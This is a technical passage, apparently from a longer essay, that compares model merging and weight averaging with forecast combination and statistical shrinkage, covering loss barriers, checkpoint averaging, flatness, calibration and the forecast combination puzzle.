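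Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model share all of its pretraining. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (*What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, 2020) fine-tuned pairs of classifiers from one ImageNet model on chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and quick drawings. They generally found no barrier between the two models in a pair, and some of the networks in between were slightly more accurate than both. Pairs trained on the same data from random weights had clear barriers, again even when both models started from identical weights.

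Fine-tuned pairs were also closer together in parameter space. On clip art they were 178 units apart, compared with 822 for pairs trained from scratch. But on chest X-rays the distances were 200 for fine-tuned pairs and 255 for pairs trained from scratch, which still had a barrier. Distance alone therefore doesn't determine whether two networks will average well.

Neyshabur and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models had more of their mistakes in common than models trained from scratch. Starting from the same pretrained model makes parameter averaging possible, but it also leaves less unshared error for averaging to cancel.

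*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that even language models fine-tuned from the same pretrained start, on tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, can settle in a few separate low-loss regions, or basins. Reordered units probably don't explain this, because when the researchers searched for a better matching of units within each attention head, a component of these models, the best matching was the order the units already had. Models in the same basin tended to handle unfamiliar data in similar ways, so different basins may reflect different ways of doing the task. Wortsman and colleagues also found barriers between some fine-tuned versions of CLIP, mainly those trained with high learning rates.

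### Noise and lag along a single run

Checkpoints from one run share a long history, so barriers between them are less of a concern. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, estimates the downhill direction from a small random batch of examples, so every step is partly noise, which averaging the checkpoints can reduce.

Take a single parameter θ whose best value is 0, with loss θ²/2. The slope of the loss at θ is θ itself. Suppose that each batch misjudges the slope by a random amount with variance 1. With learning rate η, one training step is

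new θ = θ − η(θ + noise).

On average, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − η. Noise keeps θ from settling there, so in the long run θ fluctuates around the minimum with variance η/(2 − η).

When η is 0.1, that variance is 0.053. A learning rate of 0.01 would reduce it to 0.005, but a parameter starting at 10 would still be about 3.7 away from the minimum after 100 steps, whereas the higher rate would have brought it almost to the minimum. Developers usually deal with this by decaying the learning rate, so that steps are large early and small at the end. They can instead keep η at 0.1 and average the last 1,000 values, which gives a variance of about 0.001. Averaging only the last 10 values reduces the variance from 0.053 to just 0.038, because neighbouring values are strongly correlated. Correlated errors limit the benefit of averaging forecasts in the same way.

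Ruppert in 1988 and Polyak in 1990 proposed averaging for convex problems, where the landscape is a single bowl, as it is here. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) connects the method to current practice, arguing that averaging along a training run reduces noise and might substitute for learning-rate decay.

Averaging does harm if the model is still moving quickly. Suppose the checkpoints are far enough apart for their noise to be independent, with variance 1, and that a parameter has been approaching its best value at a steady speed and has just arrived. The average of the last N checkpoints lags behind the newest by (N − 1)/2 intervals. If the parameter moves a distance v per interval, the expected squared distance of the average from the best value is

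((N − 1)v/2)² + 1/N.

| Checkpoints averaged | Not moving (v = 0) | Moving slowly (v = 0.1) | Moving fast (v = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 5.16 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 22.61 |

If the model has stopped moving, every extra checkpoint improves the average. If it's moving slowly, averaging a handful is best, and if it's moving fast, the newest checkpoint alone is better than any average in the table.

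### Merging checkpoints during pretraining

ByteDance researchers tested this in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*. They pretrained ordinary (dense) language models with 411 million to 70 billion parameters. They also pretrained mixture-of-experts models, which have 7 billion to 200 billion parameters but use only some of them at a time. The learning rate stayed constant for most of training and decayed at the end. Averaging checkpoints from the constant phase gave large gains.

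| Model (total parameters) | Test | Before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, 13 billion | HumanEval (programming) | 31.1 | 36.6 |
| Mixture of experts, 100 billion | HumanEval | 54.3 | 61.6 |
| Dense, 70 billion | HumanEval | 50.6 | 57.9 |
| Dense, 70 billion | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.9 | 91.3 |

These comparisons overstate the benefit of averaging, because the unmerged checkpoints still had a high learning rate, which a developer would normally decay before releasing a model. For a fairer comparison, the researchers took the 13-billion-parameter model after 1.4 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training and continued it in two ways for another 250 billion tokens, once with a constant learning rate and once with decay. The average of the constant-rate checkpoints performed much better than both runs at first, and later about as well as the decayed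 one. In some other runs, particularly of larger models, merging checkpoints from the decay phase did beat the final decayed model. But averaging mostly gave a preview of what decay would achieve, as one would expect if both remove the same noise.

The results also show this lag. After 204 billion tokens, when the model was still changing quickly, averages of checkpoints 16 billion or 32 billion tokens apart scored below the unmerged model. Their oldest checkpoints had seen only about 60 billion and 44 billion tokens, respectively. As training went on, the interval mattered less and including more checkpoints became useful. At the end of training, an average of 15 checkpoints scored nearly one point higher than an average of three.

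The researchers compared equal coefficients with coefficients that increased linearly or exponentially towards the newest checkpoint. At 204 billion tokens, all of them improved on the unmerged model, and the linear coefficients did best. Of the two exponential versions, the one that weighted recent checkpoints more heavily did better. Later in training the differences became negligible, and the researchers used equal coefficients from then on because they were simple and stable.

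The linear version should help early because it gives recent checkpoints more weight. With ten checkpoints, its coefficients run from 1/55 to 10/55, so the average lags by 3 intervals, compared with 4.5 for equal coefficients. It also leaves about 27% more noise variance. The shorter lag outweighs the extra noise while the model is moving quickly, but the linear version is slightly worse after the model has settled.

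Results from continuing training from a merged checkpoint also suggest that averaging helps by reducing noise. The loss started slightly lower than in a run from an ordinary checkpoint, but the two losses soon converged. Further training would put the noise back, whereas moving to a better region of the loss landscape should have had a more lasting effect.

The paper explains the gains by treating the loss near a minimum as a quadratic bowl. With some rearrangement, its derivation gives

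members' mean loss − loss of the average = ½ × mean of (θᵢ − θ̄)ᵀH(θᵢ − θ̄),

where θ̄ is the averaged parameters and the matrix H records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The right-hand side is the spread of the checkpoints, with most emphasis on the directions in which the loss curves most. It has the same form as Krogh and Vedelsby's equation for predictions, a parallel that the paper does not draw. The researchers suggest that merging is more likely to beat the typical member when the checkpoints deviate from the minimum in opposing directions. In a true bowl, though, it always beats the typical member unless the checkpoints are identical. Opposing deviations make the gain larger, and so make it more likely that the average will beat the best checkpoint too.

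### Wide valleys

Noise reduction cannot explain every gain from averaging checkpoints from a single training run. *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues, 2018) introduced stochastic weight averaging. After most or all of the usual training, the researchers continued with a learning rate that stayed high or repeatedly jumped back up, saved checkpoints at regular intervals, and averaged them with equal coefficients. Ten passes over ImageNet with this method improved the accuracy of three networks by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points.

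Training doesn't reach the middle of a good region by itself because the network has so many parameters. A single wandering parameter often passes close to its value at the minimum, but millions of parameters practically never do so at the same time. If each of d parameters has independent noise with variance s², the network is nearly always about s√d from the centre, close to the surface of a sphere with that radius. Averaging N independent checkpoints shortens this distance to about s√(d/N), so the average lies inside the sphere.

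An averaged network can do better on new data without having a lower training loss. In a close comparison on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, the average had a slightly higher training loss than a conventionally trained network, but its test error was about 1.5 points lower.

Izmailov and colleagues attribute this to a slight shift between the training and test loss landscapes, which otherwise have similar shapes. For example, the training loss might form a valley with steep walls and a flat floor from −1 to 1. Ordinary training stops at 0.9, and the average of several stopping points is near 0. If the floor for test data runs from −1.2 to 0.8, the point at 0.9 is on the wall but the average is still on the floor. In their experiments, the conventionally trained network lay close to a steep rise in loss along the line between it and the averaged network, which lay in a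 flatter part.

Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, applied the same idea to distribution shift, where the two landscapes should differ more. They proved a bound of the form

test loss < worst training loss within distance γ + ½ × difference between domains + confidence term.

The confidence term depends on factors including the amount of training data and the complexity of the network. In a flat region, the worst loss nearby is only slightly higher than the loss at the point, so the bound is lower there. The method averages the parameters after every training step over a stretch of the run selected using the validation loss. It raised average accuracy on DomainBed from 63.3% to 66.9%, compared with 65.3% for the best rival methods.

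They also measured flatness by how much the loss rose when they moved a fixed distance from each solution in 100 random directions. Their averages were flatter than the solutions found by ordinary training or by sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains for flatness directly by reducing the worst loss near the current parameters. Further support came from a comparison with two popular ways of altering training images, which helped only on familiar domains, while SAM and parameter averaging helped on unfamiliar ones too.

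### Is flatness the cause?

Ramé and colleagues, who favour error cancellation as the explanation, object that the bound doesn't explain why averaging helps so much under distribution shift. The bound adds separate terms for flatness and for the difference between domains, so a flatter region lowers it by the same amount however large the shift is. This criticism of the bound is fair, but it weakens the picture of two shifted valleys less, because in that picture a larger shift does make a central position more valuable.

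Ramé and colleagues also raise experimental objections. If flatness causes the improvement, SAM should be about as accurate as averaging whenever it finds equally flat solutions. On OfficeHome, they measured the curvature of the loss and found that SAM's solutions were at least comparable in flatness to averages of checkpoints from a single run, but less accurate on the unfamiliar domain. Cha and colleagues, however, found averages to be flatter than SAM's solutions. The two groups used different measures on different image collections, so it's hard to say who is right.

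Flatness is also hard to define. In a relu network, multiplying one layer's parameters by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 can leave every output unchanged, yet it changes how sensitive the loss is to a given change in the parameters. Izmailov and colleagues cite an argument by Dinh and colleagues that no known definition of sharpness can explain generalisation on its own.

The best test of whether flatness explains the accuracy gain from averaging is to combine averaging with SAM. Ramé and colleagues found that the combination gave flatter solutions than either method alone, so if the explanation is right, the combination should also be the most accurate.

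| Accuracy on unfamiliar domains (%) | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| DomainBed, single model | 63.3 | 64.5 |
| DomainBed, average along one run | 66.9 | 65.5 |
| OfficeHome art test, single model | 62.9 | 63.5 |
| OfficeHome art test, average of 20 runs | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| OfficeHome art test, average of 60 runs | 67.7 | 67.4 |

SAM improved single models but made the averages worse. The differences on OfficeHome are small, but the 1.4-point difference on DomainBed, from Cha and colleagues' own experiments, is harder to dismiss. Ramé and colleagues attribute the worse averages to SAM making checkpoints more alike, and they found that checkpoints from a SAM run made less diverse predictions.

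A smaller experiment by Wortsman and colleagues supports the same conclusion. On ImageNet, averaging two ordinary fine-tuned models gained 0.5 points over their mean accuracy, while averaging two models fine-tuned with SAM gained only about 0.25. Averaging one of each gained almost 0.6 and produced the most accurate of the three averaged models. The gain was smaller when both models were in flatter regions of the loss and larger when the two had been trained differently.

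These results show that flatness isn't sufficient, but it may still matter, since SAM improved single models' accuracy in all three comparisons (ImageNet, DomainBed and OfficeHome). Averages might be flat simply because they lie in the middle of a region, and the flatness itself might contribute only part of the benefit. Finding the middle of one run also doesn't capture the whole gain. When Wortsman and colleagues averaged models from different runs, each already an average along its own run, accuracy improved again.

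### When a soup beats a prediction average

The approximation behind the error-cancelling view gives the order of magnitude of the gap between a parameter average and a prediction average, but not its sign. Wortsman and colleagues derived a formula that does give a sign, for two models and the usual loss for classifiers. The second model has coefficient α, and the prediction average uses the raw scores for each label. Then

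loss of the soup − loss of the prediction average ≈ (α(1 − α)/2) × (V − C).

C is the second derivative of the soup's loss with respect to α, which measures the curvature of the loss along the line between the two models. A larger C favours the soup. When C is positive, the loss along the line is shaped like a bowl, with the two models on its sides and the soup nearer the bottom.

The confidence term, V, depends on how much the difference between the two models' scores varies across labels. This variance is calculated for each input, with labels weighted by the soup's probabilities, then averaged over all inputs and multiplied by the square of a scaling factor that adjusts how confident the scores are. V is never negative, so it always favours the prediction average. It is small if the models give similar scores or if the soup puts nearly all its probability on one label.

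For example, suppose that on a yes-or-no question the second model scores "yes" 2 points higher than the first, while both give "no" the same score. The variance is 1 if the soup gives "yes" a probability of 50%, and 0.04 if it gives "yes" 99%. With equal coefficients and no rescaling, this term gives the prediction average an advantage of 0.125 in the first case and 0.005 in the second.

If a network's scores were a linear function of its parameters, the loss would still curve along the line, because the loss is a curved function of the scores. V is the amount of that curvature. In a linear network, C equals V, so the soup and the prediction average must have the same loss. The soup does better when the loss curves more sharply than it would in a linear network, and worse when it curves less sharply. A bowl-shaped loss is therefore not enough to make the soup better than the prediction average.

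A large C is also consistent with the idea that flat solutions generalise well. The curvature here is along one line, and it is high when the members lie partway up opposite sides of a valley. If the loss is completely flat and the models make the same predictions, both terms vanish and the choice of method makes no difference.

Wortsman and colleagues tested the formula on 21 pairs of CLIP models with different coefficients, using ImageNet and five shifted test sets. When they excluded models trained at the highest learning rate, the formula's predictions correlated strongly with the actual differences in loss and error, and usually had the right sign. Models trained at the highest learning rate had moved far from their common starting point, so the researchers did not expect the approximation to be accurate for them. This limits the formula's use as a warning, because these models are the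 most likely to have a barrier between them.

The formula compares a soup with a prediction average, so it does not directly show that either beats its members. Wortsman and colleagues support that claim with evidence that prediction averages of neural networks often beat their best member. When one does, a soup with a similar loss should too. In their experiments, the accuracy of the two methods was closely related, but prediction averages were generally more accurate on ImageNet and soups on the shifted test sets.

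### Accuracy without better calibration

The two methods clearly differed in calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 20 versions of CLIP that differed only in their random seed, then compared the uniform soup of these models with the average of their predictions. Both improved accuracy, but only the prediction average improved calibration.

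A likely reason is that a prediction average becomes less confident when its members disagree. For example, if one model gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question a score of 3 (a probability of 95%) and another gives it −1 (27%), the average score is 1 (73%). A soup is a single network with no separate predictions to average, so it can be as confident as any of its members on a question where they disagree.

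This difference in calibration is also evidence that a soup does more than approximate the average of its source models' predictions with less compute. If the two produced almost identical scores, they would be almost equally well calibrated. The approximation can evidently be close enough to give similar accuracy and still miss differences in confidence. A developer who uses a model's confidence to decide which cases a person should review would need to check calibration again after merging.

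### What has no counterpart in forecasting

Forecasters can average a statistical model's forecast with a committee's guess. The two need no common structure or history, and their average is always a number between them. Forecast combination has no counterpart to loss barriers, loss basins, the order of a network's internal units, or the flatness of the loss around an averaged model.

If a forecaster averages the parameters of two linear regressions on the same inputs, the resulting model gives exactly the average of their forecasts. With relu, averaging parameters and averaging outputs can give different results. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Weight-Averaged Model-merging* that internal signals of equal size and opposite sign can cancel when they are averaged before relu, whereas averaging after relu keeps the positive signal at half its strength.

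Averaging checkpoints along a single run resembles the smoothing of a time series in forecasting, rather than forecast combination. In both, a longer moving average removes more noise but lags further behind a trend. ByteDance's researchers call their equal average a "simple moving average" and cite a paper on time-series forecasting, but they don't take the comparison further.

The squared-error guarantee limits how bad an averaged forecast can be, but averaging the parameters of accurate networks can produce a network no better than random guessing. Developers can guard against this by testing the merged network, and the networks at a few other points on the line between its sources, before they rely on the merged one.

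## The case that averaging pulls models back towards their common start

An average of fine-tuned models usually lies closer to the pretrained model than its members do. If two models have each moved 10 units from the pretrained model, in directions 60 degrees apart, their average is 8.7 units from it. Fine-tuning might move models too far, in which case averaging would help by bringing them partway back. In the explanations based on error cancellation or a better position in the loss landscape, being closer to the pretrained model doesn't matter in itself.

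Statisticians use a similar method called shrinkage, deliberately pulling a noisy estimate towards a fixed reference point and accepting some bias to reduce the noise.

### Why a biased estimate can be better

Suppose an unbiased estimate has an error variance of 4, and the reference point happens to be 4 units from the true value. Moving the estimate a fraction a of the way to the reference point multiplies the noise by 1 − a and adds a bias of 4a. The expected squared error becomes

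4(1 − a)² + 16a².

This is 4 with no move. It falls to 3.2 at a = 0.2, returns to 4 at a = 0.4, and reaches 5 at a = 0.5, so a small pull helps but one beyond 0.4 does harm.

The reference can also be a second noisy estimate, such as the result of a similar trial at another hospital. *Optimal Model Averaging* (Grimberg, Hartley and colleagues, 2021) analyses this case for a single unknown mean. If the estimate has expected squared error e₀ and the independent reference has e₁, the best fraction of the way to move towards the reference is e₀/(e₀ + e₁), which cuts the estimate's error by that same fraction. A small enough move always helps if the original estimate has any noise, but moving more than twice the best distance makes the estimate worse. Going halfway helps only if e₁ is less than three times e₀, the same limit as for averaging two forecasts with uncorrelated errors.

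The difficulty is that the best fraction depends on the true value, which nobody knows. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein published a way around this for anyone estimating several quantities at once. Let y be a list of d independent estimates, each with normally distributed noise of variance σ², and let ν be any list of fixed reference values. Their formula is

shrunken estimate = ν + (1 − (d − 2)σ² / ‖y − ν‖²) · (y − ν).

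The James–Stein estimator, which shrinks the observations y towards a fixed point ν, has a lower expected total squared error than y when there are three or more quantities, whatever their true values. Shrinking helps because noise tends to push y away from any fixed point. The expected squared distance between y and ν is the squared distance between the true values and ν plus dσ², where d is the number of quantities and σ² is the noise variance of each. We can therefore use the observed distance to estimate roughly how much of it is noise.

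For example, with 100 estimates and a noise variance of 1, an observed squared distance of 200 is presumably about half noise, and the formula moves the estimates 49% of the way to the reference. If the squared distance is 10,000, they move only 1% of the way, so a badly chosen reference does little harm. The guarantee applies to the total error, so individual estimates can still get worse.

### Forecasts and regressions

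Hendry and Clements (2004), in *Pooling of forecasts*, mention shrinkage in passing as one possible reason why combining forecasts works. They suggest that if the future value is an unknown parameter and each forecast is an estimate of it, the average may be a better estimate. But the explanation they develop is that forecasting models are wrong in different ways and that economies undergo sudden shifts. The analogy with James and Stein is loose, because their method shrinks estimates of several quantities towards a fixed point, and averaging forecasts of one number involves neither several quantities nor a fixed point.

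Peng (2023), in *Model averaging*, proves a closer connection for linear regression. The regressions are nested, meaning the smallest uses a few explanatory variables and each larger one adds another group. Averaging them scales down what the later groups add to the prediction, because fewer of the models include those groups. An equal average of three models keeps all of the first group's contribution, two-thirds of the second's and one-third of the third's.

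Equal coefficients shrink these contributions without regard to how noisy they are. Peng's result is about fitted coefficients, chosen with a criterion that estimates the prediction error from the data. If each group's multiplier could take any value from 0 to 1, the fitted multiplier would be

1 − (expected squared noise in the contribution) / (squared size of the contribution),

or zero if that is negative. This is a version of the James–Stein formula, applied to each group separately with zero as the reference. Real averages also have to keep the first group whole and shrink each later group at least as much as the one before, so Peng describes model averaging as a variation on Stein's method.

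### How far to pull fine-tuned models

A similar calculation works for models fine-tuned on one task with different random seeds. Suppose each task vector is τᵢ = s + nᵢ, where s is the signal common to every run and nᵢ is noise specific to run i. With millions of parameters, independent noise vectors are almost exactly orthogonal to one another and to s. Let every task vector have length 1, and let c be the cosine of the angle between any two. Two task vectors share only the signal, so ‖s‖² = c and ‖nᵢ‖² = 1 − c.

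The mean task vector τ̄ keeps the whole signal and 1/N of the squared noise, so its squared length is c + (1 − c)/N. The squared distance between the signal and a multiple t of this mean is

‖tτ̄ − s‖² = t²(c + (1 − c)/N) − 2tc + c.

Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives

t = c / (c + (1 − c)/N) = Nc / (1 + (N − 1)c).

The table works this out for c = 0.5, which makes the true signal 0.71 units long.

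| Models (N) | Length of the mean task vector | Best multiple (t) | Squared error of the mean | Squared error after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.045 |

Averaging noisy task vectors already shortens them, as the second column shows. It does this by cancelling noise and adds no bias, since the expected mean task vector is s for any number of models. This part of the pull towards the start is error cancellation in parameter space. Under the shrinkage argument, developers should also multiply the mean by t. Doing so cuts the remaining squared error by a third with two models, but by only 9% with ten.

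The rule can also be read as a forecast combination that includes the base. The merged model is θ₀ + tτ̄, in which the base has a coefficient of 1 − t. When c is 0.5, this coefficient is 1/(N + 1), so the best merge is an equal average of the N fine-tuned models and the base. Equal weights make sense in this case because the base, which lacks the signal, is as far from the ideal parameters as each noisy member. If c is higher, the base is further away than the members and gets a smaller share.

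### Testing the rule on CLIP

Jang, Yun and Han (2024), in *Model Stock*, derived the same rule geometrically, by looking for the point nearest the centre of many fine-tuned models using only a few of them. They fine-tuned 50 copies of a CLIP model on ImageNet with different seeds. Within each layer, the task vectors had nearly equal lengths and nearly equal angles between them.

| Model | Distance from the average of all 50 | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Mean accuracy on five shifted test sets (%) |
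|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 13.1 | 79.7 | 46.4 |
| Average of 2 | 9.2 | 80.2 | 47.8 |
| Average of 3 | 7.4 | 80.4 | 48.2 |
| Average of 5 | 5.6 | 80.5 | 48.5 |
| Average of 50 | 0 | 80.6 | 48.9 |

The distances are almost exactly what independent noise would produce, given that the averaged models are themselves among the 50. Jang and colleagues also made artificial models by adding random noise to the average of all 50. These were about as accurate on ImageNet as real models at a similar distance from that average, which suggests that the differences between seeds are of little use for the task.

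In another comparison, they mixed pairs of models trained with different settings, and ImageNet accuracy rose. But when they replaced each model with the average of 20 copies trained with the same settings and different seeds, mixing these averages brought no further gain. On familiar data, the benefit seems to come mainly from removing noise rather than from diverse settings. Ramé and colleagues found their evidence for diversity in unfamiliar domains, so the two findings are compatible.

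The cleanest test of shrinkage applies the rule to finished models and compares the result with their plain average.

| Models merged | ImageNet: plain average (%) | ImageNet: with extra pull (%) | Shifted sets: plain average (%) | Shifted sets: with extra pull (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.2 | 80.3 | 47.8 | 50.4 |
| 3 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 48.2 | 50.2 |

The extra pull made almost no difference on ImageNet but added 2 points or more on the shifted sets. Jang and colleagues attribute the improvement to being closer to the centre. That can't be the whole reason, because two models with the extra pull scored 50.4% on the shifted sets, while the average of all 50, which is practically at the centre, scored only 48.9%. The rule pulls less when there are more models, and its advantage over the plain average shrank to 1.4 points for the largest group tried.

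A better explanation is that the best point for unfamiliar images lies between the base and the centre. Jang and colleagues found this for each shifted set when they mapped the error around these models. For ImageNet-V2, whose pictures resemble the originals, the best point was close to the one for ImageNet, but for harder sets it was much nearer the base. Only part of what the models learned from ImageNet carries over to such pictures, so even a noise-free task vector would be too long. If the ideal is a fraction r of the signal, the same derivation gives a best multiple of rt instead of t. The angle between the task vectors determines t but not r. Jang and colleagues conclude that no single mixing ratio suits every shift.

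They also tested a version that merges two models after every pass through the data. It scored 79.9% on ImageNet and 51.0% on the shifted sets, against 79.8% and 52.1% for a uniform soup of 48 models. Using the base as a reference therefore recovered most of the benefit of a large soup with about a twenty-fourth of the training. Calculating one angle for the whole network, rather than one for each layer, lowered accuracy on the shifted sets by 2.4 points.

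### Mixing one model with its starting point

Shrinkage requires only one fine-tuned model. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, averaged a fine-tuned model with its own starting point, a method they named WiSE-FT. They began with a large CLIP model that could already classify ImageNet pictures by matching them to captions, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet.

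| Accuracy (%) | Start | Fine-tuned | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 (a new set of similar photographs) | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and so on) | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs an older network got wrong) | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
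| Mean of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet by almost 10 points but lowered it on four of the five shifted test sets. An equal average of the original and fine-tuned weights beat both models on all six test sets. Choosing the mixing coefficient after seeing the results would have added at most half a point to the ImageNet score or to the mean score on the shifted sets.

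Averaging fine-tuned models alone cannot be relied on to restore an ability that every run lost during fine-tuning, because the loss is a shared error and remains in the average. The starting model still has the ability, so including it can bring some of it back. Developers may not notice the loss unless they test for it. In one comparison by Wortsman and colleagues, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies 0.3 points apart, but accuracies under distribution shift that differed by as much as 8 points.

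It is less clear that the gain comes from being nearer the start. When the researchers fine-tuned only the final layer, mixing the parameters was mathematically equivalent to averaging the two models' outputs. The equal mix still beat both models under shift, scoring 75.9% against 73.4% for the start and 72.6% for the fine-tuned model. The two models made different mistakes, and the start tended to be more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet. Averaging their scores therefore combined two unusually complementary forecasts, and the result leaned towards whichever model was more likely to be right.

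The researchers also tried penalizing the parameters for moving away from the start during fine-tuning, but no penalty strength matched the best results from mixing. If distance from the start were all that mattered, the penalty should have worked about as well.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the method to a different trade-off. As fine-tuning on worked solutions continues, a language model's first answer is more often right, but its answers become less varied, so extra attempts help less. In the paper's experiments, mixing a late checkpoint with one from early in fine-tuning, rather than with the pretrained model itself, kept the accuracy of the late checkpoint and the variety of the early one. Reinforcement learning that started from the mixed model then reached higher first-answer accuracy, with less data, than when it started from either checkpoint.

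### Where the explanation fails

Shrinkage does not explain the gains from averaging checkpoints of one pretraining run. Pretraining starts from random values with no abilities worth recovering, so moving back towards them only undoes training. The lag that hurt some of ByteDance's early averages was a pull back towards that start.

Averaging along a single fine-tuning run is a less clear case. The DomainBed runs began from a useful pretrained network, and including earlier checkpoints would tend to keep the average closer to it. That could account for some of the surprisingly large gain from averaging within one run, but we can't separate this effect from noise reduction using the accuracy figures.

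Wortsman and colleagues point out that their method requires a starting model that can already attempt the task, which rules out a network with a new, randomly initialised final layer. But that model can perform poorly. On satellite and wildlife images it scored below 30%, and averaging it equally with the fine-tuned model still improved accuracy under distribution shift by 3.5 and 6.2 points over the fine-tuned model alone.

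The rule based on angles has a different weakness: when the members were trained for different tasks, their task vectors may be nearly at right angles, and the rule then treats everything specific to one task as noise. With five models and a cosine of 0.05 between task vectors, t is only 0.21, so the merged model keeps about 4% of each task vector. This may be why Model Stock barely changed the base model when Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, applied it to publicly available language models.

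Finally, the difference between the base and its fine-tuned versions may be exactly the change the developer wanted. The angle between task vectors helps show how noisy they are, but not whether the base's old behaviour is worth keeping. Pulling a model towards its base can restore an image classifier's ability to recognise sketches, but it can also restore a safety-tuned model's willingness to answer harmful requests.

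## The case that better coefficients cannot be estimated

Cancelling errors, finding a better point in parameter space and pulling models back towards their start are all reasons to average, but they don't explain why the members should count equally. When forecasters fit coefficients to past forecasts, the combination is often no better than a plain average and sometimes worse. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. It is a puzzle because giving a larger coefficient to a forecaster who is usually more accurate ought to help, and past forecasts show roughly how much larger it should be. The usual explanation is that better coefficients exist, but real records are too short to find them.

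### Decades of plain averages

In the field's first famous example, better coefficients would barely have reduced the error. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reprints the monthly errors of Bates and Granger's two sets of airline forecasts for 1953. The mean squared error was 196 for one set, 188 for the other and 150 for their equal average. The best fixed coefficients for those twelve months, calculated in hindsight from the same errors, are 0.47 and 0.53. They would have lowered the mean squared error from 150.0 to 149.9.

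Spyros Makridakis and colleagues then ran a larger comparison, a competition on 1,001 time series published in 1982, in which a simple average outperformed the individual methods. In 1989 Robert Clemen reviewed the literature and found that simple averages often did better than more refined combinations. He asked why simple averages worked so well and when other methods would work better.

Stock and Watson (2004) combined forecasts of output growth in seven developed countries. According to Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015) in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, the forecasts came from small models that each used past growth and one economic predictor. The simple average was among the best ways to combine them, along with other methods whose coefficients responded little to past data. In 2013 Véronique Genre and colleagues tried many combinations of the forecasts in the European Central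 Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Wang and colleagues report that few beat the simple average for GDP growth and unemployment. Some complicated methods looked promising, but Qian and colleagues note that the methods' advantage became unclear once the test period included the financial crisis.

The M4 competition of 2018 produced evidence for both sides. An equal average came third on the yearly series, and a median of four simple methods came sixth overall for point forecasts. But the overall runner-up, by Pablo Montero-Manso and colleagues, used learned coefficients. Their program measured features of each series, such as trend strength, and learned from the whole collection which of nine standard methods to favour for series with those features. Lichtendahl and Winkler's trimmed mean, which was almost as accurate, used only some of the nine. Dropping methods is also a way of setting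 coefficients, though a crude one.

The evidence mostly concerns coefficients fitted to one short history at a time. It may also slightly overstate how well the plain average performs because, as Qian and colleagues point out, researchers have less reason to write about the average when it does badly. The average's lead can also be tiny. Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis (2009) re-examined one of Stock and Watson's examples and concluded that the lead had no practical significance.

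### The best coefficients in theory

Put the members' error variances and covariances in an N-by-N matrix Σ, with the variances on the diagonal. If the forecasts are unbiased and the coefficients must sum to one, the combination with the lowest error variance has coefficients

c* = Σ⁻¹1 / (1′Σ⁻¹1),

where 1 is a column of N ones, 1′ is the same column written as a row, and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of Σ. The error variance of this combination, σ²opt, is 1/(1′Σ⁻¹1). When the errors are uncorrelated, each member's coefficient is proportional to one divided by its error variance. Correlation lowers the share of a member whose errors mostly repeat those of a better one.

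With two forecasts whose errors have covariance σ₁₂, the first coefficient is

c* = (σ₂² − σ₁₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂).

Suppose two forecasts have error variances of 1 and 1.5, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The covariance is then 0.612, the optimal coefficients are 0.696 and 0.304, and the optimal combination has an error variance of 0.882. An equal average has an error variance of 0.931, so it achieves 58% of the possible improvement over the better forecast.

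The optimal coefficients can also be negative. For two forecasts, they lie between 0 and 1 only if the correlation between the errors is below the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, as Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle*. If the standard deviations are 10 and 12 and the correlation is 0.9, the coefficients are 1.29 and −0.29. The two forecasters' errors usually have the same sign and the second forecaster's are larger, so when the second forecast is above the first, both are probably too high. The optimal combination is therefore below the first forecast in that case. The combination's errors have a standard deviation of 9.9, compared with 10 for the better forecaster and 10.7 for the equal average.

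Clive Granger and Ramu Ramanathan showed in 1984 that an ordinary regression of the outcomes on the forecasts gives these same coefficients when they are constrained to sum to one. That makes the puzzle harder to explain, because a regression with one or two unknowns is among the most reliable statistical methods.

### What it costs to estimate them

The cost of estimation is easiest to derive for two forecasts. Let D = e₁ − e₂ be the difference between their errors. A combination that gives the first forecast a coefficient c has the error e₂ + cD. At the optimum, the combination's error is uncorrelated with D, since otherwise a slightly different c would reduce it further. A forecaster who misses c* by δ therefore has an error variance of

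σ²opt + δ² var(D).

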